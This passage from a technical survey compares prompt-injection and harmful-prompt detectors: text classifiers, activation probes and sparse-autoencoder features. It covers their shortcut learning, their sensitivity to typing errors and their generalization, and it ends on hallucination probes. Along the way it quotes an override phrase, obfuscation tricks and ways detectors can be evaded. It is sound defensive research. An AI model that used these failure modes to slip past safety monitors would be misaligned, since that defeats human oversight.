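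*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* reports that adding new kinds of training example can help far more than using a larger model or more of the same data. Three sizes of DeBERTa had mean accuracies between 73.2% and 80.4% on a test with withheld attack types, and larger models were not consistently better. Training on all of the data instead of a quarter of it also made little difference. Adding 24 examples of two withheld types, encoded instructions and instructions split into pieces, raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those two types.

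But all 24 new examples were attacks, and the classifier seems to have learned a new shortcut, that encoded text is malicious. In a separate test with unfamiliar encodings, it caught 96.0% of attacks, up from 23.3%, but correctly classified only 9.3% of harmless encoded prompts, down from 92.0%. A developer would need to add harmless encoded prompts as well.

### Rewriting prompts to separate style from content

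In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines as probes on the last token's final-layer hidden state in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the training datasets. On unseen datasets, the probes caught 0.4% to 43.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 0% to 30.5% of those in HarmBench, and correctly passed 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

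A larger base model didn't help. With one of the two training sets, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 41.7% of AdvBench and the one on Llama-3.1-70B only 16.7%. More varied training data probably would have helped. Fomin's probe, which used the same 8-billion-parameter model but was trained on every other dataset in the collection, including HarmBench, caught 90.8% of AdvBench. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, which is much closer to Wang and colleagues' results.

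Scores near zero suggest that the probes had learned a misleading feature, possibly the form of the sentence. ForbiddenQuestions, one of the harmful training sets, consists of questions, while Alpaca, the harmless one, is mostly instructions. AdvBench is also mostly instructions, so a probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would label AdvBench prompts harmless.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes, a simple classifier, on counts of single words and of two- and three-word sequences. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so a probe's near-perfect score on such data is poor evidence that it detects harmful meaning. But they tested the classifier only on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on, so the result does not show that word counts generalize as well as hidden states.

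In the more informative rewriting experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites into a different style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The meaning was harmless both times, so the style of the original prompts must have caused most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

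Changing the classifier or the layer did not solve the problem. On Gemma-3-4B, a support vector machine, a logistic regression and an MLP with 100 hidden units all passed between 23% and 30% of the rewrites. The MLP did somewhat better on the paraphrases, scoring 90.2% compared with 82.7% for the support vector machine. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench prompts.

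Wang and colleagues conclude that learning surface patterns is inherent to probing, which is stronger than their evidence supports. Their training data contained no harmless prompts in the style of the harmful ones, so a probe could predict the label from style as well as from meaning. Adding some of the rewrites to the training data, labelled harmless, would show whether the hidden states lack the signal or the probe gives it too little weight. When asked directly, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of the original prompts correctly. This shows that they can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not that their hidden states contain the answer before they are asked.

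### Interpretable features against raw activations

SAE features could in principle avoid this problem. If one feature represented harmful intent and another represented question marks, a probe that used only a few features might pick the right one. But on Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's SAE probe had a weighted accuracy of 74.5%, 7.3 points below the probe on raw activations. BIPIA accounts for more than two thirds of that gap, and the SAE probe beat the raw-activation probe on nine of the 17 datasets. The choice of layer can't explain the SAE probe's lower accuracy. The SAE uses activations from layer 27 rather than layer 31, but a probe on raw activations from layer 27 reached 82.3%.

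On Gemma-3-27B the order was reversed, with 76.2% for SAE features and 68.3% for raw activations. The reversal may be largely due to where the thresholds were set. The raw probe's AUROC of 0.920 guarantees that some threshold gives at least 80% accuracy averaged over the two classes, so its 68.3% probably reflects a badly placed threshold more than a poor ranking. The reversal still shows that an ordering found on one base model may not hold on another.

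Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes, which used up to 128 features chosen for the largest average difference between the two classes, beat the best alternative on only 2.2% of the datasets. When the SAE probes took each feature's highest value across all tokens, they beat probes that read only the last token 19.6% of the time. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also pool over tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from pooling rather than from the SAE features.

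Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on eight tasks with shifted data, such as translated prompts or altered names. SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression on raw activations. In one task, a probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French, where it barely responded to the phrase. The feature's label was accurate for English text, but someone reading it would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

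Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful intent. They trained on HarmBench and Alpaca, adding jailbreaks to some prompts and wrapping others in harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a harmful request. The test set used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of about 0.999 on this test set. Probes using about 20 SAE features matched it on data like the training set but did worse on the test set. The team had expected the SAE probes to do better on new data because they were simpler and used interpretable features.

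This is partly because SAEs lose information. An SAE can turn its features back into an approximate copy of the hidden state, and Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on those copies. These probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the originals on familiar data and 0.048 lower on new data, so an in-distribution test would have missed almost all of the loss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features and found that the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

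A linear probe on raw activations can also fail to generalize when a model packs more concepts into a hidden state than it has dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers this case, in which the probe can separate the classes in its training data and still fail on a new combination of familiar concepts.

SAE features were more useful for finding faults in the training data. In an early version of their experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating HarmBench from Alpaca responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions and the harmful prompts were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, which probably helped the linear probe reach 0.999. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text more often ended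 in a full stop. They could also find this flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large body of other text and looking at the tokens with the highest scores.

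## A character n-gram detector for prompt injection trained on matched data

A detector trained on datasets like Fomin's can learn to recognise a prompt's source instead of the attack in it. A developer can try to prevent this by choosing training data in which source, topic and style don't predict the label. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) did this for a very simple detector and argued that careful data selection can matter more than model size.

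The detector is the first filter in a larger pipeline and checks every request, so it has to be fast. It is meant to detect prompts written to take control of a model, for example by overriding its instructions or extracting its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). A request for bomb-making instructions doesn't count as an attack unless it also includes an attempt to take control of the model.

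### Character sequences and a linear classifier

The features record which sequences of three to five characters occur in a prompt. A sequence can include the space before or after a word but doesn't run into the next word. With an underscore marking a space, the three-character sequences in "ignore" are "_ig", "ign", "gno", "nor", "ore" and "re_". Corll kept at most 15,000 sequences, each occurring in at least five training prompts. The features are sparse, meaning nearly all are zero for any one prompt.

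As in hate-speech detection, character features make the classifier harder to evade. Changing "instructions" to "instruct1ons", for example, leaves "instr" and "ons" intact. In Corll's early experiments, features based on word sequences worked well for detecting role-play and override attacks but missed obfuscated text and instructions hidden in other content.

The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up one learned weight for each sequence present:

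f(x) = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ.

Here xⱼ is 1 if sequence j occurs in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The detector flags any prompt with a positive score. In its standard form, SVM training minimises

½ Σⱼ wⱼ² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where yᵢ is +1 for attacks and −1 for harmless prompts, and C (1 in Corll's case) sets how much errors count relative to large weights. An attack that scores above 1, or a harmless prompt that scores below −1, adds nothing to the second sum. The weights therefore depend mainly on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Harmless prompts that resemble attacks tend to be such examples, so adding them can change the classifier a lot.

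### Matching attacks with harmless prompts

Corll divided the training data into 32 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of attack and four languages (English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic). Within each cell, the attacks and harmless prompts have similar formats, topics and lengths. A typical English cell has 234 attacks and 199 harmless prompts, and a typical Russian one has 31 and 27. Attacks make up between 50% and 56% of the examples in every language, so the classifier gains almost nothing from recognising the language.

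Corll filled 31 of the cells with about 5,000 prompts from public data. The exception was the cell for Russian prompts that try to bypass constraints, for which Corll found no usable attacks. The method matches groups of prompts rather than individual ones, and can remove only the shortcuts that the developer thought to match on.

### The comparison with a transformer

Corll compared the SVM with the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a transformer with 22 million parameters, on 524 held-out prompts. The main metric was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which is another name for the true-positive rate:

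F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For the SVM, TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 476 / (476 + 31 + 10) = 92.07%, where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of missed attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character SVM | 238 of 248 | 31 of 276 | 88.5% | 92.07% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) | 110 of 248 | 14 of 276 | 88.7% | 59.14% |

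The SVM also took less than a millisecond per prompt, compared with a median of 49 milliseconds for Prompt Guard. This speed makes it attractive as a first filter, but the comparison with Prompt Guard is weak evidence about classifier capacity. Corll used Prompt Guard as Meta released it, whereas the SVM's training data covered the same languages and kinds of attack as the test set and followed the same definition of an attack. The two detectors also use different features and had different false positive rates. The SVM flagged 11% of harmless prompts and Prompt Guard 5%, and Prompt Guard would have caught more attacks at a lower threshold.

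The gap is much smaller when both kinds of detector learn from the same data. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained three detectors on about 27,000 prompts. On new prompts from the same collection, F1 was 96.6% for logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs, 98.3% for DistilBERT (a small transformer) and 98.8% for DeBERTa.

### Changing only the training data

Corll's stronger evidence comes from an experiment that kept the type of classifier fixed. Corll took an earlier, larger version of the corpus, replaced matched data with unmatched data in stages, and trained the SVM three times on each mixture.

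| Share of training data that was matched | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.837 |
| 70% | 0.825 |
| 50% | 0.819 |
| 30% | 0.819 |
| 0% | 0.788 |

The total drop of 0.049 is much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.008. Well over half of the drop comes from removing the last 30% of matched data, so a modest amount of matched data gave most of the benefit.

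Corll then built a version of the corpus with stricter rules on where examples could come from. F1 rose from 0.835 to 0.926, and false alarms fell from 356 to 50. The test set also shrank from 2,386 prompts to 1,875, but that explains little of the drop in false alarms. The reported figures imply that the false-positive rate fell from about 30% to about 5%, while recall fell only from 93.1% to 90.8%. However, if the stricter rules also removed ambiguous prompts from the test set, the new test was easier, and some of the gain did not come from training.

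Corll found that 18.6% of the test set overlapped with the unmatched training data and 7% with the early matched data. Without a correction, this leakage would have made the unmatched detector look better than the matched one, because it could memorise test prompts. Corll then set the test prompts aside first and compared hashes (short fingerprints of each text) to make sure that none appeared in the training data. A hash check catches identical texts but not reworded ones, so prompts built from a shared template could still inflate the scores.

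In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran a cleaner test of matching. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of six open models that acted as agents in simulated applications, such as a bank and an office workspace, where attackers hid instructions in files and emails. In the usual training data, the harmless examples come from other points in the attacked conversations. A classifier given only text lengths and the position in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on such data.

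Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added some attacks without the formatting, but these made little difference. With the same logistic regression, the median false-positive rate fell from 59% to 17% on twins and from 95% to 11% on look-alikes.

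Adding only the twins to the training data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding an equal number of harmless examples from other points in clean conversations cut them only to 45%, so most of the benefit came from the matching rather than from the extra harmless data.

Training on matched data also cut the false-positive rate on look-alikes from 81% to 4% for a text filter that uses weighted word counts. The choice of features still mattered in applications missing from the training data. With thresholds set on the training applications, the probe flagged 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the text filter flagged 38%. With thresholds set on the new application's own traffic, the text filter flagged 87% and the probe 74%. The text filter could still separate attacks from normal traffic, but its threshold had to be reset for the new application.

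In new applications, the probe trained on matched data caught, at its default threshold, 58% of attacks written without special formatting, compared with 89% when trained on the usual data.

Other developers now build matching into their datasets. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) pairs each attacked web page with the same page without the injection. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* puts harmless and malicious instructions in the same two positions within the same prompts, so a classifier using position alone would be right only 54% of the time.

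### Text that quotes or discusses attacks

Training on matched data did not teach Corll's detector to distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while a sentence about the number of letters in "bananas" mentions it. The example comes from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), which argues that classifiers that don't make this distinction are more likely to flag people who quote hate speech to oppose it.

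Corll tested the SVM on 2,386 harmless security documents, such as white papers that quote or discuss attacks. The SVM flagged 51.9% of them, while Prompt Guard flagged 21.3%. Raising the SVM's threshold from 0 to 2 reduced its rate to 12.3%, but a higher threshold also lets more attacks through.

The formula for the score explains the failure. If a document quotes an attack in full, nearly every sequence in the attack is also in the document, so

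f(document) ≈ f(attack) + the weights of sequences found only in the surrounding text.

The classifier can avoid a false alarm only if the surrounding text has enough negative weight. It could learn negative weights for the vocabulary of security research, but an attacker could then add the same vocabulary to a real attack.

A more complex classifier on the same features would have a similar problem. "Explain why 'ignore all previous instructions' is dangerous" and "Ignore all previous instructions and explain why this is dangerous" contain almost the same character sequences. The main difference is their order, which the features don't record.

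Features that preserve word order allow a detector to learn the distinction but don't guarantee that it will. Shire and Kim tested their three detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts. Logistic regression on word counts flagged 40.9%, DistilBERT 47.0% and DeBERTa 38.3%. One explanation, from *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), is that training never penalises a model for rejecting harmless text that resembles an attack if the training data contain no such text.

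Shire and Kim therefore added 419 harmless examples with security-related language and retrained the transformers. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar prompts written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public chat and instruction datasets. DistilBERT's rate on the public prompts fell somewhat more, from 46.1% to 39.0%. The number of added examples made no clear difference to the results on public prompts, so the added examples probably resembled those prompts too little.

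### Tests where transformers do better

Corll's detector might also do worse on attacks from other sources. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a similar character SVM on unmatched jailbreak data. They also fine-tuned DeBERTa and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on the same kind of data.

| Detector | F1, same sources | Attacks caught, five unseen datasets | F1, disguised text |
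|---|---|---|---|
| Character SVM | 0.959 | 24.1% | 0.933 |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 47.9% | 0.684 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 66.5% | 0.687 |

The character SVM and the transformers performed almost equally well on familiar sources, but the transformers caught two to three times as many attacks from new ones. Some of that advantage may come from looser thresholds, since the reported precision implies that each transformer flagged about 20 of the 100 harmless prompts in the unseen datasets, while the SVM flagged about one. The SVM was far better on disguised text, in which Majhi and colleagues had replaced letters with numbers, introduced typing errors and inserted invisible characters.

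Akinrele and Gowda call detection "regime-dependent" because the best detector changed from one test set to another. The table gives macro-F1 for three of their detectors. The first two use logistic regression.

| Test set | Word counts | BGE embeddings | DeBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.595 | 0.830 | 0.935 |
| HarmBench and Alpaca (main out-of-distribution test) | 0.496 | 0.717 | 0.753 |
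| Injection attacks and harmless prompts with trigger words | 0.808 | 0.615 | 0.731 |
| Qualifire, a larger injection benchmark | 0.673 | 0.715 | 0.637 |

The benefit of better features also depended on the test. Switching from word counts to embeddings raised AUROC by 0.060 on Qualifire, less than on HarmBench and Alpaca, and lowered it by 0.276 on the prompts with trigger words.

On that test, DeBERTa caught 35.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 23.2% for word counts, despite its lower macro-F1. DeBERTa's detection rate had a standard deviation of 19 points across three resampled training sets, so this ordering is uncertain.

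None of these detectors directly tests Corll's method. Akinrele and Gowda counted words rather than characters and trained on unmatched prompts, 73% of which were attacks. Matched data might have improved all three detectors, and nobody has trained a transformer on Corll's corpus to see whether the SVM would keep its lead.

The success of word counts on trigger words does not contradict the SVM's failure on security documents. Akinrele and Gowda took their harmless test prompts from *InjecGuard* (2024), which identified words that are unusually common in attacks and used language models to write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of those words. In an everyday sentence, a word such as "ignore" adds only its own weight to the score, and the other words can outweigh it. A security document that quotes an attack receives nearly all of the weight that the attack itself would.

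## Harmful-prompt probes: where the probe reads against how it classifies

Typing errors barely affected the character SVM in Majhi and colleagues' tests, but a probe on hidden states can be much more fragile. David and colleagues' linear probe lost 12 points of TPR at 1% FPR. They also varied the classifier separately from the tokens it reads, which can help show whether the drop comes from the classifier's capacity or from the choice of tokens.

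### What a typing error does to hidden states

David and colleagues replaced single letters in 100 long prompts with neighbouring letters on the keyboard, then compared the hidden states with and without the error in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. At the misspelled token, the hidden state rotated by 43° to 56° on average, while its length barely changed. About ten tokens later, the rotation was less than 15% as large.

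If x and x′ are the hidden states before and after the error, both of length R, and θ is the angle between them, a linear probe's score can change by at most

|w·x′ − w·x| ≤ 2‖w‖R sin(θ/2).

On Llama, an error ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final hidden state by only 4.7°. A 45° rotation allows a score change about nine times as large.

How transformers work suggests why the effect is so local. A token's hidden state starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that depends only on which token it is, and each layer then adds information from earlier tokens. A typing error swaps one token for another, so the hidden state there starts from a different embedding. Later tokens keep their own embeddings and are affected by the error only through attention, which also draws on all the other earlier tokens. The surrounding words also usually make the intended word clear.

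In a short message, a typo's effect on the hidden state has few tokens over which to fade. Changing "France" to "Crance" in "What is the capital of France?" rotated the hidden state at the end of the message by 44.2°, but Llama still answered Paris. Across a wider set of prompts, a language model judged that 94.6% of the altered versions were still understood as the same request, so the probe was usually more sensitive to the errors than the model it was reading.

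### More capacity at the same token

David and colleagues tested probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 public datasets. The main probe reads only the token that marks the end of the user's message. They trained it on clean text and tested it on messages with up to five small mistakes, mostly near the end, such as a misspelled last word or a full stop in place of a question mark.

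The errors left the median score of malicious prompts unchanged, but 5% of those prompts had their scores fall by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is why AUROC hardly moved while TPR at a strict threshold fell sharply.

The next table gives the change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points. The last column is a stress test with errors in every second word, much worse than normal typing.

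| Probe | Tokens read | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| MLP | Last | −12.5 | not reported |
| Linear, averaged | Last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| MLP, averaged | All | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | All | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | All | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The last-token MLP, the capacity control, did no better than the linear probe. Both learned from clean hidden states, so neither was trained to ignore this kind of rotation. An MLP of the same size that averages its scores over the whole message lost only 0.3 points. The choice of tokens therefore mattered far more than the choice of classifier when the errors were near the end.

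### Errors throughout the message

The same averaging MLP did worst when the errors affected every second word. Averaging dilutes one bad token among many good ones, but it helps little when half the words are wrong. Attention and MultiMax can give more weight to tokens that still carry a clear signal, which probably explains why they lost less than 4 points.

The linear probe at the last token lost 6.9 points when errors were spread through the message, compared with 12.0 when they were near the end. The probe reads only the end of the message, and the spread-out errors don't change the final punctuation and often don't change the last word. Most of the other errors are far enough away that their effect has faded by the last token.

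Averaging alone can't explain the MLP's 16.8-point loss, because the linear probe that averages the last 16 tokens also weights them equally and lost only 4.5 points. The two probes differ in both classifier and window. Testing a linear probe averaged over the whole message would show which difference is responsible, but David and colleagues did not do so. Classifier capacity could matter because, if errors push hidden states in random directions, the resulting changes in a linear score tend to cancel in the average, while those in an MLP's score may not.

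### Moving the reading point past the message

If the effect of an error fades within ten tokens, a probe can avoid most of it by reading at a later token. David and colleagues added a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message and retrained the linear probe to read at the end of it. A serving system already stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache, so it can process the suffix, run the probe, discard the suffix and answer as if it had never been there. This added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request.

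| Linear probe | TPR at 1% FPR, clean | With errors near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the end of the message | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Same, trained on text with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reads the end of the suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Training on misspelled text helped, but moving the reading point helped more and didn't require the developer to predict which errors users would make. Distance explains only part of the improvement, since putting the suffix in a separate system message, instead of at the end of the user's message, roughly halved the remaining rotation.

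These results are all in-distribution, and the suffix did not protect against typing errors in the same way on new datasets. David and colleagues repeated the tests while leaving out one dataset at a time. On the seven datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts, the ordinary linear probe's average TPR on clean text was only 38.9%. The suffix raised this to 47.2%, but typing errors lowered TPR by 4.5 points with the suffix, compared with 3.5 without it. The suffix still gave the better result overall, mainly because it helped on clean text. Changing datasets lowered the probe's TPR far more than typing errors did.

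Readout and capacity both varied in the tests on new datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC, seven new datasets |
|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 |
| MLP, average of all tokens | 0.844 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | 0.879 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.918 |

Every probe that reads more than one token beat the last-token probe, and the averaging MLP did slightly worse than the averaging linear probe. But most of these differences were no larger than the spread between datasets. Neither the last-token probe nor MultiMax was much use for telling the attacks in InjecAgent from the harmless requests in xLAM, a dataset about calling software tools. The last-token probe flagged all of the attacks but also 93% of the harmless requests, while MultiMax flagged only 7% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless requests.

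### What the suffix asks the model to do

Adding a suffix moves the point where the probe reads and also makes the model compute new hidden states. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested whether a suffix's wording matters by comparing suffixes on nine datasets containing malicious prompts, each time leaving the test dataset out of training.

On Llama-3.1-8B, telling the model to read the message carefully lowered mean AUROC by 0.4 points compared with no suffix. Asking it to classify the message as malicious or benign raised AUROC by 3.8 points, and asking it to classify the message as "A" or "B", with no explanation of the labels, raised it by 3.6. The instruction to classify seems to matter more than the meaning of the labels. The gains were smaller on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to its ceiling.

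Suffixes also helped probes that pool over many tokens. On Llama, the average gain was 1.9 points for a probe that averages over tokens and 2.3 for an attention probe. This part of the benefit is better described as a change in representation than in readout, because the suffix changes the hidden states.

The neutral suffix had almost no effect on average, but its effect varied widely across datasets. It helped on two and lowered AUROC from 83 to 63 on the password-extraction prompts in Mosscap. The near-zero average doesn't contradict the earlier gain in TPR at 1% FPR, because the two studies used different datasets and metrics.

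The effect of the reading point can also depend on the features. Fomin found that moving the reading point from the end of the user's message to the last token of the whole prompt raised the SAE probe's mean AUROC from 0.867 to 0.904. The share of features that looked like shortcuts also rose, from about 30% to 46%. Results with raw activations changed less.

### Classifiers for indirect prompt injection

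*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader kind of shift than typing errors. Its probes read an AI agent's hidden states just before the agent responds to the output of a tool, such as an email search, and predict whether that output contains injected instructions. The label marks whether the agent has seen injected instructions, regardless of whether it follows them.

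Dong and colleagues trained probes on eight combinations of attack, agent instructions and simulated workplace, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best linear probes had AUROCs of at least 0.93 on all eight models, which ranged from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they picked the best layer using the same held-out data.

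They then compared classifiers at four fixed layers. A residual MLP has extra connections that carry its input past some of the processing. The table shows the lowest and highest held-out AUROC across the four layers.

| Classifier | One layer | Three adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.948–0.972 | 0.921–0.971 |
| MLP | 0.892–0.947 | 0.892–0.927 |
| Residual MLP | 0.810–0.955 | 0.888–0.936 |

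With one layer as input, the linear probe's worst result was slightly better than the plain MLP's best. The linear probe averaged 0.964 and the residual MLP 0.897. Using three adjacent layers lowered the linear probe's average to 0.956 but raised the residual MLP's to 0.909.

This is good evidence against adding capacity by default, but part of the gap could come from the training settings. All the classifiers used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. In a separate test, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.003 cut the linear probe's average AUROC from 0.969 to 0.919, a drop nearly as large as the gap between the linear probe and the residual MLP. A fairer comparison would tune each classifier separately on data not in the final test.

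The probe's reading point had a larger effect than the choice of classifier. Dong and colleagues trained linear probes at four neighbouring tokens around the start of the agent's reply, after its written reasoning, and after its tool call. The AUROCs are averages over all layers.

| Tokens read | Qwen3-8B, training | Qwen3-8B, held-out | Qwen3.5-9B, training | Qwen3.5-9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
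| Start of reply, four positions | 0.970–0.980 | 0.936–0.950 | 0.975–0.987 | 0.718–0.843 |
| After reasoning | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.964 | 0.737 |
| After tool call | 0.877 | 0.700 | 0.947 | 0.638 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, probes at four neighbouring tokens scored almost identically on the training data but differed by as much as 0.125 on held-out data. Reading at a later token did not help here. It protects a probe from a stray typing error, but the agent's intervening reasoning and actions may obscure the signal it needs.

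### Adjacent layers and all layers

Reading more layers can help a probe if the layers aren't adjacent. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) trained harmful-prompt probes on nine models and held out one of seven benchmarks at a time. All the probes read the prompt's final token. The best single-layer probe had a mean AUROC of 0.842 on the held-out benchmarks. Training a linear probe at every layer and combining the scores with logistic regression raised this to 0.889.

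Adjacent layers hold much of the same information, so joining three of them triples the number of weights for little new signal. Sim and Park's method covers the full depth of the model but passes only one score per layer to the final classifier. The tasks also differ, so the two results are compatible. The section on hallucination probes discusses the choice of a single layer.

Sim and Park also tried a cruder classifier, which scores each hidden state by its position along the line between the average harmless prompt and the average harmful one. When it combined scores from all layers, its AUROC was 0.911 on familiar benchmarks, compared with 0.954 for fitted linear probes. On new benchmarks, both reached 0.889.

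The fitted probes separated the two classes much more sharply in training than the cruder method did, but on new benchmarks they kept only 43% of that separation on average, while the cruder method kept all of its own. This is consistent with the fitted probes relying partly on quirks of the training benchmarks. Cruder methods don't always generalize better, though. Fomin's method based on class averages was less accurate on new datasets than logistic regression.

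### Following the score through the reasoning text

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a probe thousands of tokens to read. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, used probes to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. Single-token probes had an average AUROC of 72.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 91.3 for average pooling and 92.5 for max pooling. The single-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on which token the probe read.

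Their main probe passes each hidden state through an MLP and keeps a running maximum. At token t it computes

uₜ = max(MLP(x₁), …, MLP(xₜ)),

where the maximum applies to each number in the list separately. A weighted sum turns uₜ into a score. The probe does this at about a dozen layers and combines the results into one probability, pₜ. A static probe uses only the last value. The sequence p₁, p₂, … is what Chrabąszcz and colleagues call a trajectory.

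They trained a random forest (a set of decision trees) on features of each trajectory, such as its average, slope, largest fall and final value divided by its peak. The table shows AUROC on Aegis, a safety dataset that the probe itself was not trained on.

| Model | Static probe | Trajectory classifier, no Aegis training | Trajectory classifier, trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 73.4 | 81.6 | 84.6 |
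| Qwen3-4B | 87.5 | 86.3 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.9 | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.6 | 81.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0 | 78.6 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 30.7 | 80.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.2 | 83.5 | 90.7 |

Without any training on Aegis, the trajectory classifier beat the static probe there on six of the seven models. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report an average gain of 21.7 points across all tests where the static probe scored below 70. On Aegis, however, only two static probes scored below 70, and both were worse than chance. The average gain on the other five models was 4.7 points. Even Qwen3-14B's gain of 8.4 points is uncertain, because the standard errors were 6.1 points for the static probe and 4.8 for the trajectory classifier. On ToxicChat, where the static probe already did well, the trajectory features added little or nothing.

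The gain doesn't seem to depend on the particular list of features. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network directly on the trajectories, so it could learn its own features. It showed the same pattern on new data, with scores equal to or slightly below those of the random forest.

For harmful answers, the most useful features described the score's level near the end of the reasoning, such as its final value and its average over the last third. Similarly, when Sim and Park compared features across layers, those describing which side of the boundary a prompt was on, and how far from it, did as well as their full set, while those describing movement from one layer to the next added almost nothing. For errors in mathematics, though, how much the score fluctuated was more informative.

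The static probe and the trajectory classifier differ in their training labels as well as their readout, although Chrabąszcz and colleagues say that only the readout differs. The static probe was trained on existing datasets placed in a fixed template, using the datasets' original labels. The trajectory classifier, a random forest, was trained on the models' own reasoning, labelled by whether the answer that followed was harmful. It therefore had more relevant training data as well as extra capacity. Retraining the static probe on the same examples and testing both on Aegis would show how much of the gain comes from following the score over time.

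## Hallucination probes: two studies that vary one design choice at a time

Two studies of hallucination probes mostly change one design choice at a time, so the causes of their results are easier to identify than the cause of the trajectory classifier's gain. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, and a hallucination probe predicts whether the model's answer is correct. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney", the probe should give that answer a low score. An application can then withhold low-scoring answers or pass them to a person.

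### The prediction-rejection ratio

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much the remaining answers improve as an application rejects the most doubtful ones. Let A be the average quality of the remaining answers, averaged again over all rejection rates. Then

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

Suppose the probe ranks four answers from most to least doubtful in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. A perfect ranking would put both wrong answers first.

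| Answers rejected | Share correct, probe | Share correct, perfect ranking | Share correct, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.500 |

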